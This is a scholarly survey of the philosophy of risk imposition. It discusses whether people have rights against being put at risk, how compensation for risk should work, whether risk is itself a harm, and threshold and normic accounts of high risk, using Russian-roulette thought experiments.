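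McCarthy also uses compensation to argue against the High-Risk Thesis. People sometimes owe compensation for an injury even when the risk they imposed was very small. This is easier to explain if small risks infringe rights than if only high risks do. In *Liability and risk*, McCarthy (1996) had already proposed a theory of liability centred on imposing a risk, rather than on the usual requirements that the defendant harmed the claimant and was at fault.

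The Natural Lottery Rule fails when nothing could make up for the harm. Handfield and Pisciotta, who defend McCarthy's theory in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, discuss a case from his earlier article. Scientists inadvertently expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of developing an incurable and fatal cancer. If she has to wait for compensation until she is dying, no sum will be enough. The Direct Payment Rule works better here because she might have agreed beforehand to run so small a risk for a modest payment, and the scientists could pay her that amount now.

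Handfield and Pisciotta describe another rule of McCarthy's for cases in which nobody can tell what caused an injury. If a chemical raises someone's risk of a disease from 10% to 15% and they get the disease, whoever released the chemical pays a third of the cost, because the chemical contributed 5 of the 15 percentage points of risk.

### One right instead of two

If we have a right against risk as well as a right against harm, we seem to be entitled to compensation twice. Suppose Ben knocks down a pedestrian and her injuries cost $5,000. He has infringed her right that he not impose the risk, and under the Natural Lottery Rule he owes her $5,000 for that. He has also infringed her right that he not harm her, and seems to owe another $5,000. McCarthy calls this result absurd. He avoids it by denying that she has a separate right against being harmed. He therefore gives up the Harm Thesis,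 at least if it asserts a right distinct from the one in the Risk Thesis.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the right against risk already covers knowingly harming someone, which is the same as knowingly imposing a risk with a probability of one. If Ben deliberately breaks the pedestrian's leg, McCarthy can still say that he infringed her right and that the burden was enormous.

However, the problem of double payment can't be McCarthy's best reason for dropping the Harm Thesis, because a single payment might satisfy both duties. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest something similar about two careless people who jointly cause one injury. Each may owe the victim the full cost, but once one has paid, the other arguably owes her nothing. Ben might likewise infringe two rights but owe only $5,000 in all.

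McCarthy's better reason is his assumption that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences, not on what actually happens. If that is correct, a separate right against actual harm does not affect what people may do.

The drawback is that McCarthy has less to say about people who do get hurt. Suppose two equally careful drivers impose the same tiny risk on two pedestrians, and one pedestrian dies while the other is unharmed. In McCarthy's view, both drivers infringed the same right to the same degree. The driver who killed someone incurs a further duty to compensate, but the dead pedestrian can't benefit from that. Many people would say that this driver infringed a more important right, even if he was not to blame. Thomson can agree, but she has to deny that the other driver infringed any right.

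### Whether the duty to compensate brings paralysis back

Critics argue that McCarthy's account of compensation brings back the paralysis he set out to avoid. On his theory, a guarantee fully compensates someone for a risk only if whoever imposes the risk is certain to honour it, and he accepts that this is never certain. An uninsured driver with no savings can promise to pay for a lifetime of nursing care, but the promise is worth very little to the pedestrians he passes. No promise is enough when the risk is of death, because nobody can compensate the dead.

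If the guarantee is worthless, the people exposed seem to be owed direct payment. Suppose we value a life at $10 million. A one in ten million risk of death then costs $1, so a driver who imposes it on 200 strangers owes $1 to each, or $200 for the trip. Few people could afford to make such payments regularly, and most of the money would be spent on finding the people owed.

Handfield and Pisciotta propose a form of insurance in which everyone who imposes risks pays into a common fund, and the fund compensates whoever gets hurt. In their example, each of ten drivers imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the others. The expected cost of each risk is $10, so each driver owes the fund $90, or $10 for each of the other nine. On average, the ten drivers would cause 4.5 injuries costing $900 in total, which equals their combined contributions. Drivers don't have to pay the people they endanger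 directly, and an injured person's compensation doesn't depend on what the driver who hit them can afford.

A fund still can't bring anyone back to life. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* takes the stricter view that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that exceeds what could realistically be repaired. If McCarthy accepted a similar limit for fatal risks, he would have to forbid driving after all.

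McCarthy has a better reply in the medicine example. If I am dying, I may take your medicine even if I am penniless and will never be able to pay you back. An infringement can therefore be permissible even when the person who commits it can't compensate anyone. Likewise, a driver may drive even if he can't compensate the people he passes, so paralysis in the strict sense does not return. But McCarthy's view still has the odd result that ordinary people come to owe thousands of tiny amounts of compensation every day, which nobody ever pays or thinks of claiming.

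He could avoid these debts by giving up the link between infringing a right and owing compensation, as *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* recommends. Thomson's objection from compensation would then also lose its force. But McCarthy could no longer use the right against risk to explain why Ben must pay the pedestrian he knocks down, which was one of his reasons for believing in the right.

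## Whether being put at risk sets a person back

A right usually protects an interest. On Joseph Raz's theory, one person has a right against another only if an interest of the first is reason enough to put the second under a duty. Anna's right that Ben not break her leg, for example, protects her interest in having a working leg. If the sleeper has a right that nobody play Russian roulette on him, we should be able to say which of his interests the player damaged, but he slept through the click and his life went on as before.

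One answer is that the risk was itself a harm. Thomson rejected the claim that every disadvantage is a harm, but there are other arguments that risk is a harm. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, explains why a successful argument would be convenient. Many people think the state may restrict only conduct that harms others. Many also think a right is stronger the more its holder would suffer if others ignored it, and that defensive force must be in proportion to the harm it prevents. If roulette harms the sleeper, these principles apply to it directly. Rowe adds that many people think we owe compensation only to those we have harmed.

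Most writers who think risk can be a harm use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. Feinberg gave special weight to "welfare interests", such as health and freedom from coercion, which people need whatever their other goals. To count as a harm, a risk that never materializes would have to set back an interest of this kind.

### Preferences

Finkelstein (2003) argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, we prefer to have a chance of something good and to avoid a chance of something bad. We are better off when we get what we prefer and worse off when we don't. Anyone who imposes an unwanted risk on us therefore makes us worse off, even if the bad outcome never happens.

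Oberdiek and the legal philosopher Stephen Perry doubted that this could work, whichever preferences Finkelstein counted. People's actual preferences can be foolish or badly informed. For example, someone who doesn't know they have developed a cherry allergy may want a slice of cherry pie. We could instead ask what people would prefer if they knew all the facts, but then, in Oberdiek's words, "risk just disappears". A sleeper who knew all the facts would know whether the gun was going to fire, and would have reason to object only if it was.

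Bowen thinks Finkelstein can escape this dilemma by asking what people would want if they knew everything except the outcome. Suppose the cherry allergy causes a reaction only half the time. A man who knew this, but not whether he would react today, would still face a risk and might well choose not to eat the pie. Likewise, a sleeper who knew only that one chamber in six held a bullet would want the player to put the gun down.

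Bowen's own objection is that we want to avoid risks only for the sake of something else. In an example he takes from Chris Heathwood, Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good. In the same way, the sleeper wants not to be at risk of death because he wants not to die. He didn't die, so not getting the safety he wanted didn't set him back.

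Some people might want safety for its own sake. To test this, Bowen imagines a woman who would be so well compensated for an injury that she doesn't care whether it happens, but who still objects to being at risk of it. If the risk doesn't make her anxious and she doesn't dislike gambling, it is hard to see what she is objecting to. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou nonetheless defends the view that exposure to an unwanted risk can harm people, while acknowledging that this view is widely unpopular. But even if a few people do want safety for its own sake, the argument would show only that risks harm those few, and playing Russian roulette on a man who simply wants to stay alive is just as wrong.

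### Dignity

In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) argues that some risks damage our interest in dignity, that is, in having others treat us as their moral equals. In one of her examples, a daughter aims at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but has to give up when a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off, because her daughter has made her a target and so denied her equal moral worth.

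Placani limits her argument to people who endanger others without their consent in order to harm them. She contrasts them with Martin, who puts obstacles in the way of drivers in a drag race because he thinks it will be more fun. He means to make the race more dangerous, but he would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A roulette player who wants only a thrill is more like Martin than like the daughter, and a drunk driver doesn't even want the danger. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but she doesn't work out which ones do, so her argument doesn't yet cover most of the risks people impose on one another.

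The legal theorist Heidi Hurd objected that calling a risk of wrong a wrong is circular, and others have said the same about calling a risk of harm a harm. Placani replies that being made a target is one harm and being shot is another, which may or may not follow from the first. This answers the charge of circularity, but Bowen thinks Placani still has the explanation backwards. In Bowen's view, endangering people is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to do so, so the disrespect can't explain why we owe it to them.

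Rowe uses a version of roulette to separate contempt from risk. Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench, and means to kill him. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. When she pulls the trigger, there is no real chance that she will shoot him, yet she treats him with as much contempt as if the bullet were live. Rowe concludes that if the contempt harms Adam, the harm comes from how she acted and not from any real danger.

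Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that a risk is ever a harm in itself. He distinguishes our core interests, such as life and health, from secondary interests that we have only because of them. For example, because I have an interest in your not injuring me, I also have an interest in your not trying to injure me or taking certain risks of injuring me. Perry's "strong intuition" is that you don't harm me merely by acting against one of these secondary interests.

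Placani replies that Perry assumes his conclusion by supposing that the risk sets back no core interest. But Perry supposes this only to isolate the effect of the risk, after allowing that a risky act might also terrify or demean its victim. If attempted murder demeans its victims, Perry can agree that it harms them. He and Placani would then disagree mainly about whether to describe the indignity as part of the risk.

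### A trap on the path

Oberdiek thinks that even unintended risks can set people back, an account he began in articles in 2009 and 2012 and completed in *Imposing Risk* (2017). One of his examples is a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Suppose that on the way she narrowly misses a pedestrian, who doesn't notice. Oberdiek thinks that if the pedestrian found out, he could truthfully tell the driver that she had wronged him, even though he suffered neither injury nor distress. Oberdiek therefore looks for a setback in what he calls the pedestrian's "normative life", rather than in his body or experience.

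Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, because the real chance of harm depends on how we describe the act. He adds that we have a duty to describe the risks we impose in a way we could justify to the people exposed, which means giving each risk its "gravest characterization". For example, the owner of a West Virginia coal mine must consider the danger to people who work in the mine, because the average danger to everyone in coal country would be misleadingly low.

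Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, agrees that a reasonable person's evidence is the right standard but finds the rule about the gravest description unclear. Inattentive miners face a higher risk than careful ones, and miners who don't wear their safety equipment may face a higher risk still, so the owner can't tell from the rule which description to use. Simons also questions why the description should favour the person exposed when most of us both impose risks and bear them, as drivers do.

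Oberdiek then argues that a risk takes away acceptable options. He borrows Raz's view that people lead autonomous lives only if they have an adequate range of such options. Suppose someone hides a trap on a path, and nobody steps in it or knows it is there. People who could have walked that way safely before can't do so now. Oberdiek says the trap "renders unacceptable the exercise of the option" of stepping there. One trap makes little difference, but if there were enough of them, nobody nearby would be free to go anywhere, whether or not they knew about the traps.

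Simons draws a comparison with John Locke's example of a man who wakes up in a room with someone whose company he enjoys. He happily stays to talk, unaware that somebody has locked the door. Locke says the man stays voluntarily but is "not at liberty not to stay". If Locke is right, people can lose an option without noticing and without wanting to use it.

Oberdiek thinks risks remove options in the same way. While the drunk driver is swerving, the pedestrian can't safely step off the kerb. In an example from the 2009 article, somebody shoots at you and the bullet passes just beside your head. You don't notice, but one move to the left would have killed you, so for a moment you are not free to move safely. On Oberdiek's view, this reduces your autonomy, which is a real setback though not a material harm, and which gives others a reason not to endanger you.

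### From lost options to a right

Oberdiek doesn't conclude that every risk violates a right. He treats rights as the conclusions of moral arguments, not the premises, so we must work out which risks are impermissible before we can say people have a right against them. He also rejects the distinction between infringing and violating a right. McCarthy would say that a careful driver infringes the rights of everyone she passes, but with good enough reason. Oberdiek can say that she infringes nobody's rights, even though she slightly narrows the safe options of the people she passes.

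This avoids the countless trivial infringements that McCarthy's theory implies, but the right then can't explain why roulette is impermissible, because we would have to know that the game was impermissible before we could say that the sleeper had a right against it. McCarthy made the same complaint about a right that others not take your medicine *impermissibly*. Oberdiek can accept this because he explains the wrong by the loss of safe options and the lack of any justification for it. But his case for the right then depends heavily on whether risks remove options.

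Under Oberdiek's contractualist test of permissibility, a risk must be justifiable to each person separately. It is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it, given what that person stands to gain and lose. This test rules out roulette because the sleeper bears the whole risk and gains nothing. Other contractualists apply different tests.

The test may seem to rule out too much. Amish farmers who reject modern transport are exposed to traffic but don't drive, so it seems they could reasonably reject a principle that allows driving. Oberdiek replies that we should consider any activity "with the same risk profile", not just driving, and that the farmers impose risks too and benefit from being allowed to. Simons finds this promising but worries that it brings back the adding up of different people's gains and losses, which Oberdiek meant to avoid. The reply also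 works only if the farmers benefit from activities about as dangerous as driving, and a horse and buggy is much less likely to kill a pedestrian than a lorry on a motorway is.

### Whether the options really disappear

Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of Oberdiek's 2012 article, objects that a risk "limits" options only metaphorically, and in two ways. In some cases, the person exposed can still do everything he could do before, and the risk just makes a bad result more likely. Once the danger has passed, his options are also what they always were. The reviewer imagines pointing a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone eating dinner and pulling the trigger. If the gun doesn't fire, the diner carries on eating, and it is hard to see how he has lost any autonomy.

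The second part of this objection is weaker than the first. A man locked in a room for an hour has lost an hour's freedom, even if somebody unlocks the door before he tries to leave. Oberdiek can say that the diner likewise lost his safe options while he was in danger, but the danger lasted only for the moment it took to pull the trigger. If the wrong was that the diner had fewer safe options for a fraction of a second, it would be trivial.

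The first part of the objection is harder to answer. In one of Simons's examples, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time. Nothing the patient does will make the bleeding more or less likely. If he dies, he will lose all his options, but until then the sponge doesn't make any one of them more dangerous than another. The hidden trap is different because people can avoid it by taking another path.

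Simons also compares two threats to a man sitting in a chair. In one, you aim a gun that will kill him only if he stays still. In the other, you set up a machine that will kill him if he moves at all. If the number of lost options is what counts, the machine is worse, because it rules out every option except staying still, while the gun rules out only that one. But if the man plans to stay in his chair and you plan to kill him, the gun is clearly worse, because it is much more likely to kill him.

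The account also doesn't fit everyone whom it would be wrong to endanger. According to Bowen, a risk that doesn't result in harm can't reduce a baby's autonomy, because a baby isn't yet autonomous. Placani makes the same point about someone in a coma, who has no freedom of movement to lose. Similarly, the sleeper isn't choosing anything while the player is in his room. Oberdiek could truthfully say that the player made it unsafe for the sleeper to go on sleeping there, but that is an odd description of what was wrong with pointing a gun at his head.

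Oberdiek could also say that the roulette player put all the sleeper's future choices in danger. Bowen answers with an example of a person choosing between two doors, each of which leads to a further choice. Somebody has secretly locked the second door, but she picks the first. The lock narrowed her first choice and could have deprived her of the next one, but she still makes that one freely. By the same reasoning, the player put the sleeper's future choices at risk but didn't take any of them away.

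These objections leave Oberdiek with the more modest claim that some risks remove safe options, which is one reason not to impose them. For example, traps on a footpath make it unsafe to walk there, and a drunk driver makes it dangerous to cross the road. But the number of safe options a risk removes doesn't match how serious it is to impose that risk. Someone who learns that he was nearly killed is likely to be appalled that he could have died, not that he lost some safe options.

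### A blank cartridge and a bingo machine

Rowe argues that no account can show that a risk is itself a harm, whichever kind of probability it uses. He uses the case of the blank cartridge to object to the view that evidence-relative risk is a harm. On Beth's evidence, there is a one in six chance that she will shoot Adam, but he is in fact perfectly safe. Rowe says that the risk exists only in Beth's mind and so cannot set back Adam's interests.

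Oberdiek could reply that evidence is not just a state of Beth's mind, since any reasonable person in her position would conclude that she was endangering Adam. But that doesn't mean Adam loses any options, as a variation on the trap example shows. Suppose I hide a trap that I reasonably believe works, but its spring is broken. On my evidence, I have made the path dangerous, yet people can walk along it as safely as before. In Oberdiek's example, the path stops being safe because the trap is real, not because I have evidence of one. His account of how risk affects people therefore seems to require real dangers, even though his account of what risk is depends on evidence.

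Oberdiek might turn to real chances, but Rowe thinks they don't harm people either. He imagines that Beth has a loaded gun pointed at Adam, which will fire if her lottery machine draws ball 13 out of twenty. The machine draws a different ball, and Adam notices nothing. If the risk harmed him, Rowe asks, when did it do so? It can't have been before Beth switched the machine on, because he wasn't yet in danger, or when the ball came out, because the outcome was settled by then.

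The remaining possibility is that the risk harmed Adam when Beth pressed the start button. Rowe responds by imagining a perfect predictor who knows all the causes at work and foresees that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian who had heard the prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay nothing to have the machine stopped, though the guardian would have a reason to pay if the risk were itself a harm.

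Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers Rowe by defining the real chance of an event differently, as how strongly an ideal reasoner would expect it if the reasoner knew as much about the relevant facts as anyone possibly could. Such a chance depends on the facts and not only on what somebody thinks, as temperature does. A high temperature can make it unsafe to go for a run whether or not the runner knows about it, and Stefánsson says that a person's risk of a heart attack can damage her interest in safety in a similar way. If it is possible to predict perfectly what the bingo machine will do, then the real chance that it would kill Adam was zero all along. Adam would then never have faced a real risk, so the example would show nothing about real risks.

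This answers Rowe, but it gives little support to the claim that roulette harms the sleeper. Like Thomson's explanation of the wrong, Stefánsson's definition implies that the sleeper is at no risk once the cylinder has stopped at an empty chamber. If the stopping point was predictable, he was also at no risk while the cylinder was spinning. Yet the player's act seems just as wrong either way.

### Adding the risk to the injury

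Bowen has a further argument against treating any risk as a harm. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 0.5 chance of an electric shock and another to a 0.25 chance of the same shock, and both receive it. They seem to have suffered equal harm. But if being at risk is a harm, and a greater risk is a greater harm, the first person has suffered more harm.

Finkelstein replies that an injury absorbs the harm of the risk that led to it. Placani agrees, and compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. To see how this would work, Bowen scores the shock at 100 and each risk at its expected harm.

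| | Person with a 0.5 risk | Person with a 0.25 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if no shock follows | 50 | 25 |
| Harm if the shock follows, adding the risk | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if the shock follows, with absorption | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

With absorption, the totals are equal. Bowen objects that the same shock now makes one person worse off by 50 and the other by 75. That is less strange than it sounds. Two people who buy $100 bicycles with deposits of $50 and $25 owe different balances but pay the same total price.

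Finkelstein lacks a reason to count the harm of being put at risk as part of the harm of the injury, rather than as an addition to it. She could say that we mind the risk only because we mind the injury, so the risk adds no further harm once the injury has happened. But this makes the desire to avoid risk just like Dan's desire for snow, and Bowen has argued that frustrating such a desire is not a harm at all.

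Placani might do better to give up absorption. If a man gets an electric shock because someone tried to kill him, he has arguably suffered an insult that he would not have suffered from faulty wiring. It doesn't seem absurd to add the insult to the harm of the shock. But this is possible only because the insult is a separate injury, which again suggests that the risk itself did not harm him.

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the harm of imposing risk of harm*, similarly concludes that harm can explain why imposing some pure risks is wrong, but not why imposing pure risks is wrong in general. She distinguishes two versions of the view that imposing a pure risk is wrong because the risk is itself harmful. The first holds that risks are harmful by nature, and she argues that neither preferences nor autonomy can support this claim. The second holds that some risks happen to be harmful, which she accepts,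 but only in a narrow range of cases.

### A right without a harm

Perry denies that risks are harms but thinks that people can have a right against them. On his view, Thomson could be wrong that the sleeper has no right against the risk, even if a risk that leads to no injury is usually harmless. He compares this to a broken promise. Suppose A promises B to do a pirouette at a certain time and then doesn't, but B wasn't relying on it and never finds out. A hasn't harmed B but has violated B's right to the pirouette. Thomson should be sympathetic to this argument, since she already accepts that a stranger can infringe your right against trespass by handling you harmlessly in your sleep.

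Perry still connects the right with an interest. The sleeper has a core interest in staying alive, and therefore a secondary interest in not having people play roulette on him. The core interest will usually be safer if others have a duty to respect the secondary one. Perry thinks this is enough to justify a right, which the player violates even when the chamber is empty.

The right is meant to protect the sleeper's core interest, but he can plausibly complain even when that interest comes to no harm, because nobody can tell beforehand whether the gun will fire. A right that applied only when it fired would come too late to guide the player. This doesn't make the right a mere public rule, like the law against throwing logs into the highway. The right protects the sleeper's own life, so the player owes it to him in particular to put the gun down.

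Bowen suggests another basis for such a right, that people should be *safe* from harm. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone are both still, but the second could easily have fallen. Similarly, the sleeper is unharmed but could easily have been harmed, because the cylinder might have stopped one chamber further round. Bowen proposes that we have a right against an act only if it would make us worse off in at least one such "close" possibility, and so much worse off that others have a duty to refrain from it.

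A harmless act can violate a strong right. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person is far worse than pinching them, even if the gun doesn't fire and only the pinch does any harm. The example counts against Rowe's conclusion that because risks are not harms, imposing them is less objectionable than we might have thought. The seriousness of the act must depend on the harm that could have happened. On Bowen's proposal, the right against roulette is strong because the sleeper could easily have died.

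Bowen offers his proposal as an alternative to judging acts by the evidence, and the two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the blank that Beth loads came from a box in which every other round was live. Adam could easily have been shot, and she violated his right to be safe. Now suppose instead that a worried friend had replaced all her ammunition with blanks weeks before. Adam was then never close to being shot, so on Bowen's proposal Beth did not violate that right, although she had every reason to think she might kill him. It is hard to believe that the friend's precaution makes so much difference to Adam's complaint against Beth. If his complaint is the same in both cases, his right depends on the evidence she had when she pulled the trigger.

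## Small risks, risks spread over many people, and where to draw a line

If a right against risk depends on the agent's evidence, we still need to know how much danger the evidence has to show. On McCarthy's theory, any danger is enough. A more natural view is that we have a right only against high risks. On this view, the roulette player infringes the sleeper's right, but Anna, who makes toast next door, infringes nobody's. Thomson considered and rejected this view, the High-Risk Thesis. Song (2019), in *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions*, defends a version called the Sophisticated High-Risk Thesis, which adds that imposing a high risk can still be permissible under any of three principles, concerning consent, preventing disaster and reciprocity.

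McCarthy objects that it is far from obvious where to draw the line between high and low risks. He doesn't put much weight on this objection, because his own theory also relies heavily on intuition, including about how much good it takes to justify infringing a right. His more serious objection is that we don't need a line. If a tiny benefit can justify a tiny risk, that already explains why people may make toast despite the small risk it imposes on others.

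Whether he is right depends on how rights weigh against other reasons. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat certain kinds of reasons outright. Thomson resisted the comparison but suggested that rights might still be "high cards". If mere pleasure can never justify infringing a right, as Smith thinks, then a line would be useful after all, because it would explain why people may make toast just for pleasure.

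A line at a particular probability would be hard to apply, however. Burri argues that a conscientious person usually can't put an honest number on the risk they impose, because they know of relevant factors that they can't quantify. Ben might know how many pedestrians die per million miles driven in his country, but not how much to adjust the figure for a wet road, new tyres and a bad night's sleep. This doesn't matter for the six-chamber revolver, where the risk is well above any plausible line. The High-Risk Thesis also has trouble with two cases where we know the exact risks.

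### Roulette with a million chambers

McCarthy imagines a man who drives in the country every Sunday, purely for pleasure. Jones's house is close to his route, and each drive has a one in a million chance of killing Jones. Clearly the man may go. Now suppose he would get just as much pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones, using a gun with a million chambers and one bullet. The expected harm to Jones and the benefit to the man are the same in both cases, yet many people would say that only the drive is permissible.

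Smith gives a similar case with ordinary revolvers. The player chooses at random from 100,000 guns, which contain a single bullet between them. If each gun has six chambers, the chance of killing the victim is one in 600,000. If a high risk is anything above one in 500,000, this risk is low, so on the High-Risk Thesis the player infringes no right. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because we can add more guns until the risk is lower than that of making toast. But it would still be permissible for a bystander to use force to stop the game and for the state to punish the player, and no amount of amusement would justify playing. Song's three principles can't explain this, since they concern when a high risk is permissible.

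McCarthy thinks that imposing any risk on someone infringes a right, so he can say that the roulette player infringes Jones's right. But he thinks the same of the Sunday driver, so he needs another explanation of why pleasure justifies the drive and not the game. He appeals to intention, since the roulette player intends the risk to Jones, while the driver foresees it but does not drive because of it. Many philosophers think intended effects are harder to justify than merely foreseen ones, and McCarthy says his theory can easily take this into account.

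He then uses the point against the High-Risk Thesis. In the standard examples of wrongly intending a bad effect, people intentionally infringe rights. If million-chamber roulette infringes no right, it may not fall under any principle about intentions, and we would then have no explanation of why it is wrong.

Robert Nozick suggested a different explanation, that driving is valuable to society and an ordinary part of people's lives, whereas Russian roulette is neither. Smith doubts that this makes much difference. Making toast would still be fine if hardly anybody owned a toaster. In Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", villagers have a tradition of drawing lots every year to decide which of them to stone to death. A village with a cherished tradition of million-chamber roulette would have no better excuse for playing it on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

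### Roulette for the sake of toast

Smith offers two examples to show that intention can't explain the difference either. In one, somebody offers a man with a broken toaster a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on a sleeping person. The man only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anyone. If he pulls the trigger, he acts hardly any better than someone who plays for the thrill of imposing a risk.

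One might reply that the man intends the risk as a means of getting toast. Smith answers that the man uses the *game* as a means, just as he would normally use a toaster, and that in both cases he foresees a small risk he doesn't want. This answer is less convincing if the person offering the toast wants the sleeper to be in danger, because the man then gets the toast by endangering the sleeper. But suppose the toast is offered by a photographer who only wants a picture of somebody pulling the trigger, and would be just as happy with an empty gun. The risk is then neither the man's end nor his means, and it still seems outrageous for him to play.

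In the other example, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster solely to impose a tiny risk of death on his neighbour. The neighbour might well be disturbed by this malice if he found out. But Smith thinks it would be disproportionate for the neighbour to knock the man out, break his fingers or even smash his toaster, and vindictive for the state to punish him. Smith is inclined to think that switching the toaster on is permissible. Even if it isn't, it is nowhere near as bad as playing roulette.

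Intention seems to account for very little of the difference between roulette and toast, but McCarthy needs it to account for nearly all of it. Intentions may still matter sometimes, since these examples don't rule that out, and McCarthy could still say that the malicious toast-maker needs a better reason than a hungry one does.

McCarthy has another option, because he thinks a good theory of rights can reveal that some of our intuitions result from bias. Nobody has ever seen a gun with a million chambers, so when we picture a man aiming one at someone's head, we may be unable to believe that he is no more dangerous than a passing car. If that is the whole explanation, then the game is as permissible as the drive, and McCarthy doesn't need to mention intentions. But he would have to accept that Jones has no more reason to object to the game than to the traffic.

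### The pond and the river

McCarthy's other case, adapted from Dennis McKerlie, concerns a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He could dispose of it safely, but that would be fairly expensive. He could instead dump it in a pond, which would impose a one in 100,000 risk of death on his neighbour. Or he could pour it into a river, imposing a one in a million risk of death on each of a million people. McCarthy assumes for the sake of argument that a one in 100,000 risk of death is high and a one in a million risk is not.

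If the man uses the pond, the expected number of deaths is 0.00001. If he uses the river, it is 1, because each of the million people downstream faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the risks are independent, the chance that everyone downstream survives is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%. So the man has about a 63% chance of killing at least one person.

On the High-Risk Thesis, he infringes his neighbour's right if he uses the pond, but he infringes nobody's right against risk if he uses the river. So, other things being equal, he should choose the river, although the expected number of deaths is 100,000 times higher. According to Stockholm University's project, McKerlie had objected that theories of rights would generally recommend spreading risks thinly in this way. He thought the only remedy was to give rights to groups, which fits badly with the idea that rights belong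 to individuals.

McCarthy thinks that if the man may not use the pond, he may not use the river either. The natural explanation is that the rights of the million people downstream combine into a stronger constraint than the neighbour's right alone. They can combine only if each person has a right against a one in a million risk, as the Risk Thesis implies. McCarthy admits that philosophers understand very little about how rights combine, so he doesn't treat the case as decisive.

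If we do add up the burdens on everybody's rights, as McCarthy measures them, the total matches the expected number of deaths, not the chance that somebody dies. Suppose the chemical has a one in a million chance of killing everyone downstream and is otherwise harmless. The chance that anyone dies is then one in a million, lower than for the pond. But the expected number of deaths is still 1, and the man still imposes the same risk on the same number of people. We therefore can't use the Risk Thesis alone to determine whether a small chance of a massacre is worse than a likely single death.

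Defenders of the High-Risk Thesis also have a better reply than McCarthy allows. Most of them accept the Harm Thesis too, so they can say that the man will probably infringe somebody's right not to be killed if he uses the river, which is a good reason to prefer the pond. A difficulty remains, because there is a 37% chance that everybody downstream survives. If they do, the High-Risk Thesis implies that he infringed none of their rights, though he would have infringed his neighbour's right by using the pond, where the total risk was far smaller.

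### Risk as a need for explanation

Smith thinks we can keep the High-Risk Thesis if we change what we mean by a high risk. Suppose the player picks one of 100,000 revolvers, pulls the trigger and kills the sleeper. This would be very unlucky, but it wouldn't be mysterious, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could as easily have been in that one as in any other. Similarly, we don't need a special explanation when a particular set of numbers wins the lottery.

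On Smith's "normic" account of risk, the less abnormal a harm would be, the higher the risk of it. An outcome is *abnormal* to the extent that it needs a special explanation. Suppose Anna switched on her toaster and her neighbour died in a fire. Explaining the death would require factors beyond the act of making toast, such as faulty wiring or something flammable next to the toaster. We would also want to know why Anna didn't put the fire out or raise the alarm.

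Smith ranks the ways things could go by how normal they are. The most normal have a rank of 0, the next most normal a rank of 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal possibility in which the act leads to the harm, minus the rank of the most normal possibility in which someone performs the act. Some of the most normal ways for a game of roulette to go end with the victim's death, so the abnormality of the death is 0 however many guns there are. If the most normal fatal fire caused by Anna's toaster has a rank of 7, and the most normal ways of making toast have a rank of 0, the abnormality of a fatal fire is 7.

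The Normic High-Risk Thesis is that we have a right that others not make harm to us less abnormal than some threshold. If the threshold were 3, the roulette player would infringe a right and Anna would not. Smith doesn't say exactly where the threshold is, but he only needs it to fall somewhere between the roulette and toast cases, whereas no probability threshold can separate them once there are enough guns.

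Smith accepts probability as a measure of risk, but he thinks our ordinary idea of risk has two senses. In the probabilistic sense, doubling the number of guns halves the risk to the sleeper, which is why it may be less bad to play with more of them. In the other sense, the risk stays high however many guns there are. He thinks this second sense is the one that matters for deciding whether we have a right.

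Smith (2026) revises the scale in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson had objected that his original account assigns the maximum risk to any outcome that would be perfectly normal, even one that is far from certain. Death would then carry the same risk whether the revolver held one bullet or was full. Smith now extends the scale to include cases in which the harm's *not* happening would need an explanation, as when the victim survives although every chamber is loaded. Ordinary roulette falls in the middle of the new scale, because neither death nor survival would need an explanation. Smith still calls the risk high because death is at stake, just as we would call an even chance of death high.

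The new scale distinguishes a revolver with one bullet from a full one, but not from one with five, because with either one bullet or five, the victim could live or die without any special explanation. Smith can say that the player infringes the same right in each of these two cases, but he needs probability to explain why playing with five bullets is so much worse.

### Why a risk to the group is a risk to somebody

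The normic account also changes how the risk to a group relates to the risk to each member. If there is a high normic risk that Carla, Dev or Ed will be harmed, then there is a fairly normal way for things to go in which one of them is hurt. If that person is Dev, then by definition Dev faces a high normic risk. In a group of any size, a high normic risk that someone will be harmed means a high normic risk to at least one member. If all the members face the same risk, it is high for all of them.

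Small probabilities add up, which causes trouble for a probability threshold even when only one person is in danger. Suppose a risk of death counts as high if it is one in 100,000 or more, and each Sunday drive has a one in a million chance of killing Jones. No single drive imposes a high risk on him, but 50 drives impose a total risk of about one in 20,000. Whether the driver infringes Jones's right therefore seems to depend on whether we count a drive or a year of drives as the act. On the normic account, by contrast, if a fatal accident would be highly abnormal on each drive, then a fatal accident on any of the 50 would be highly abnormal too.

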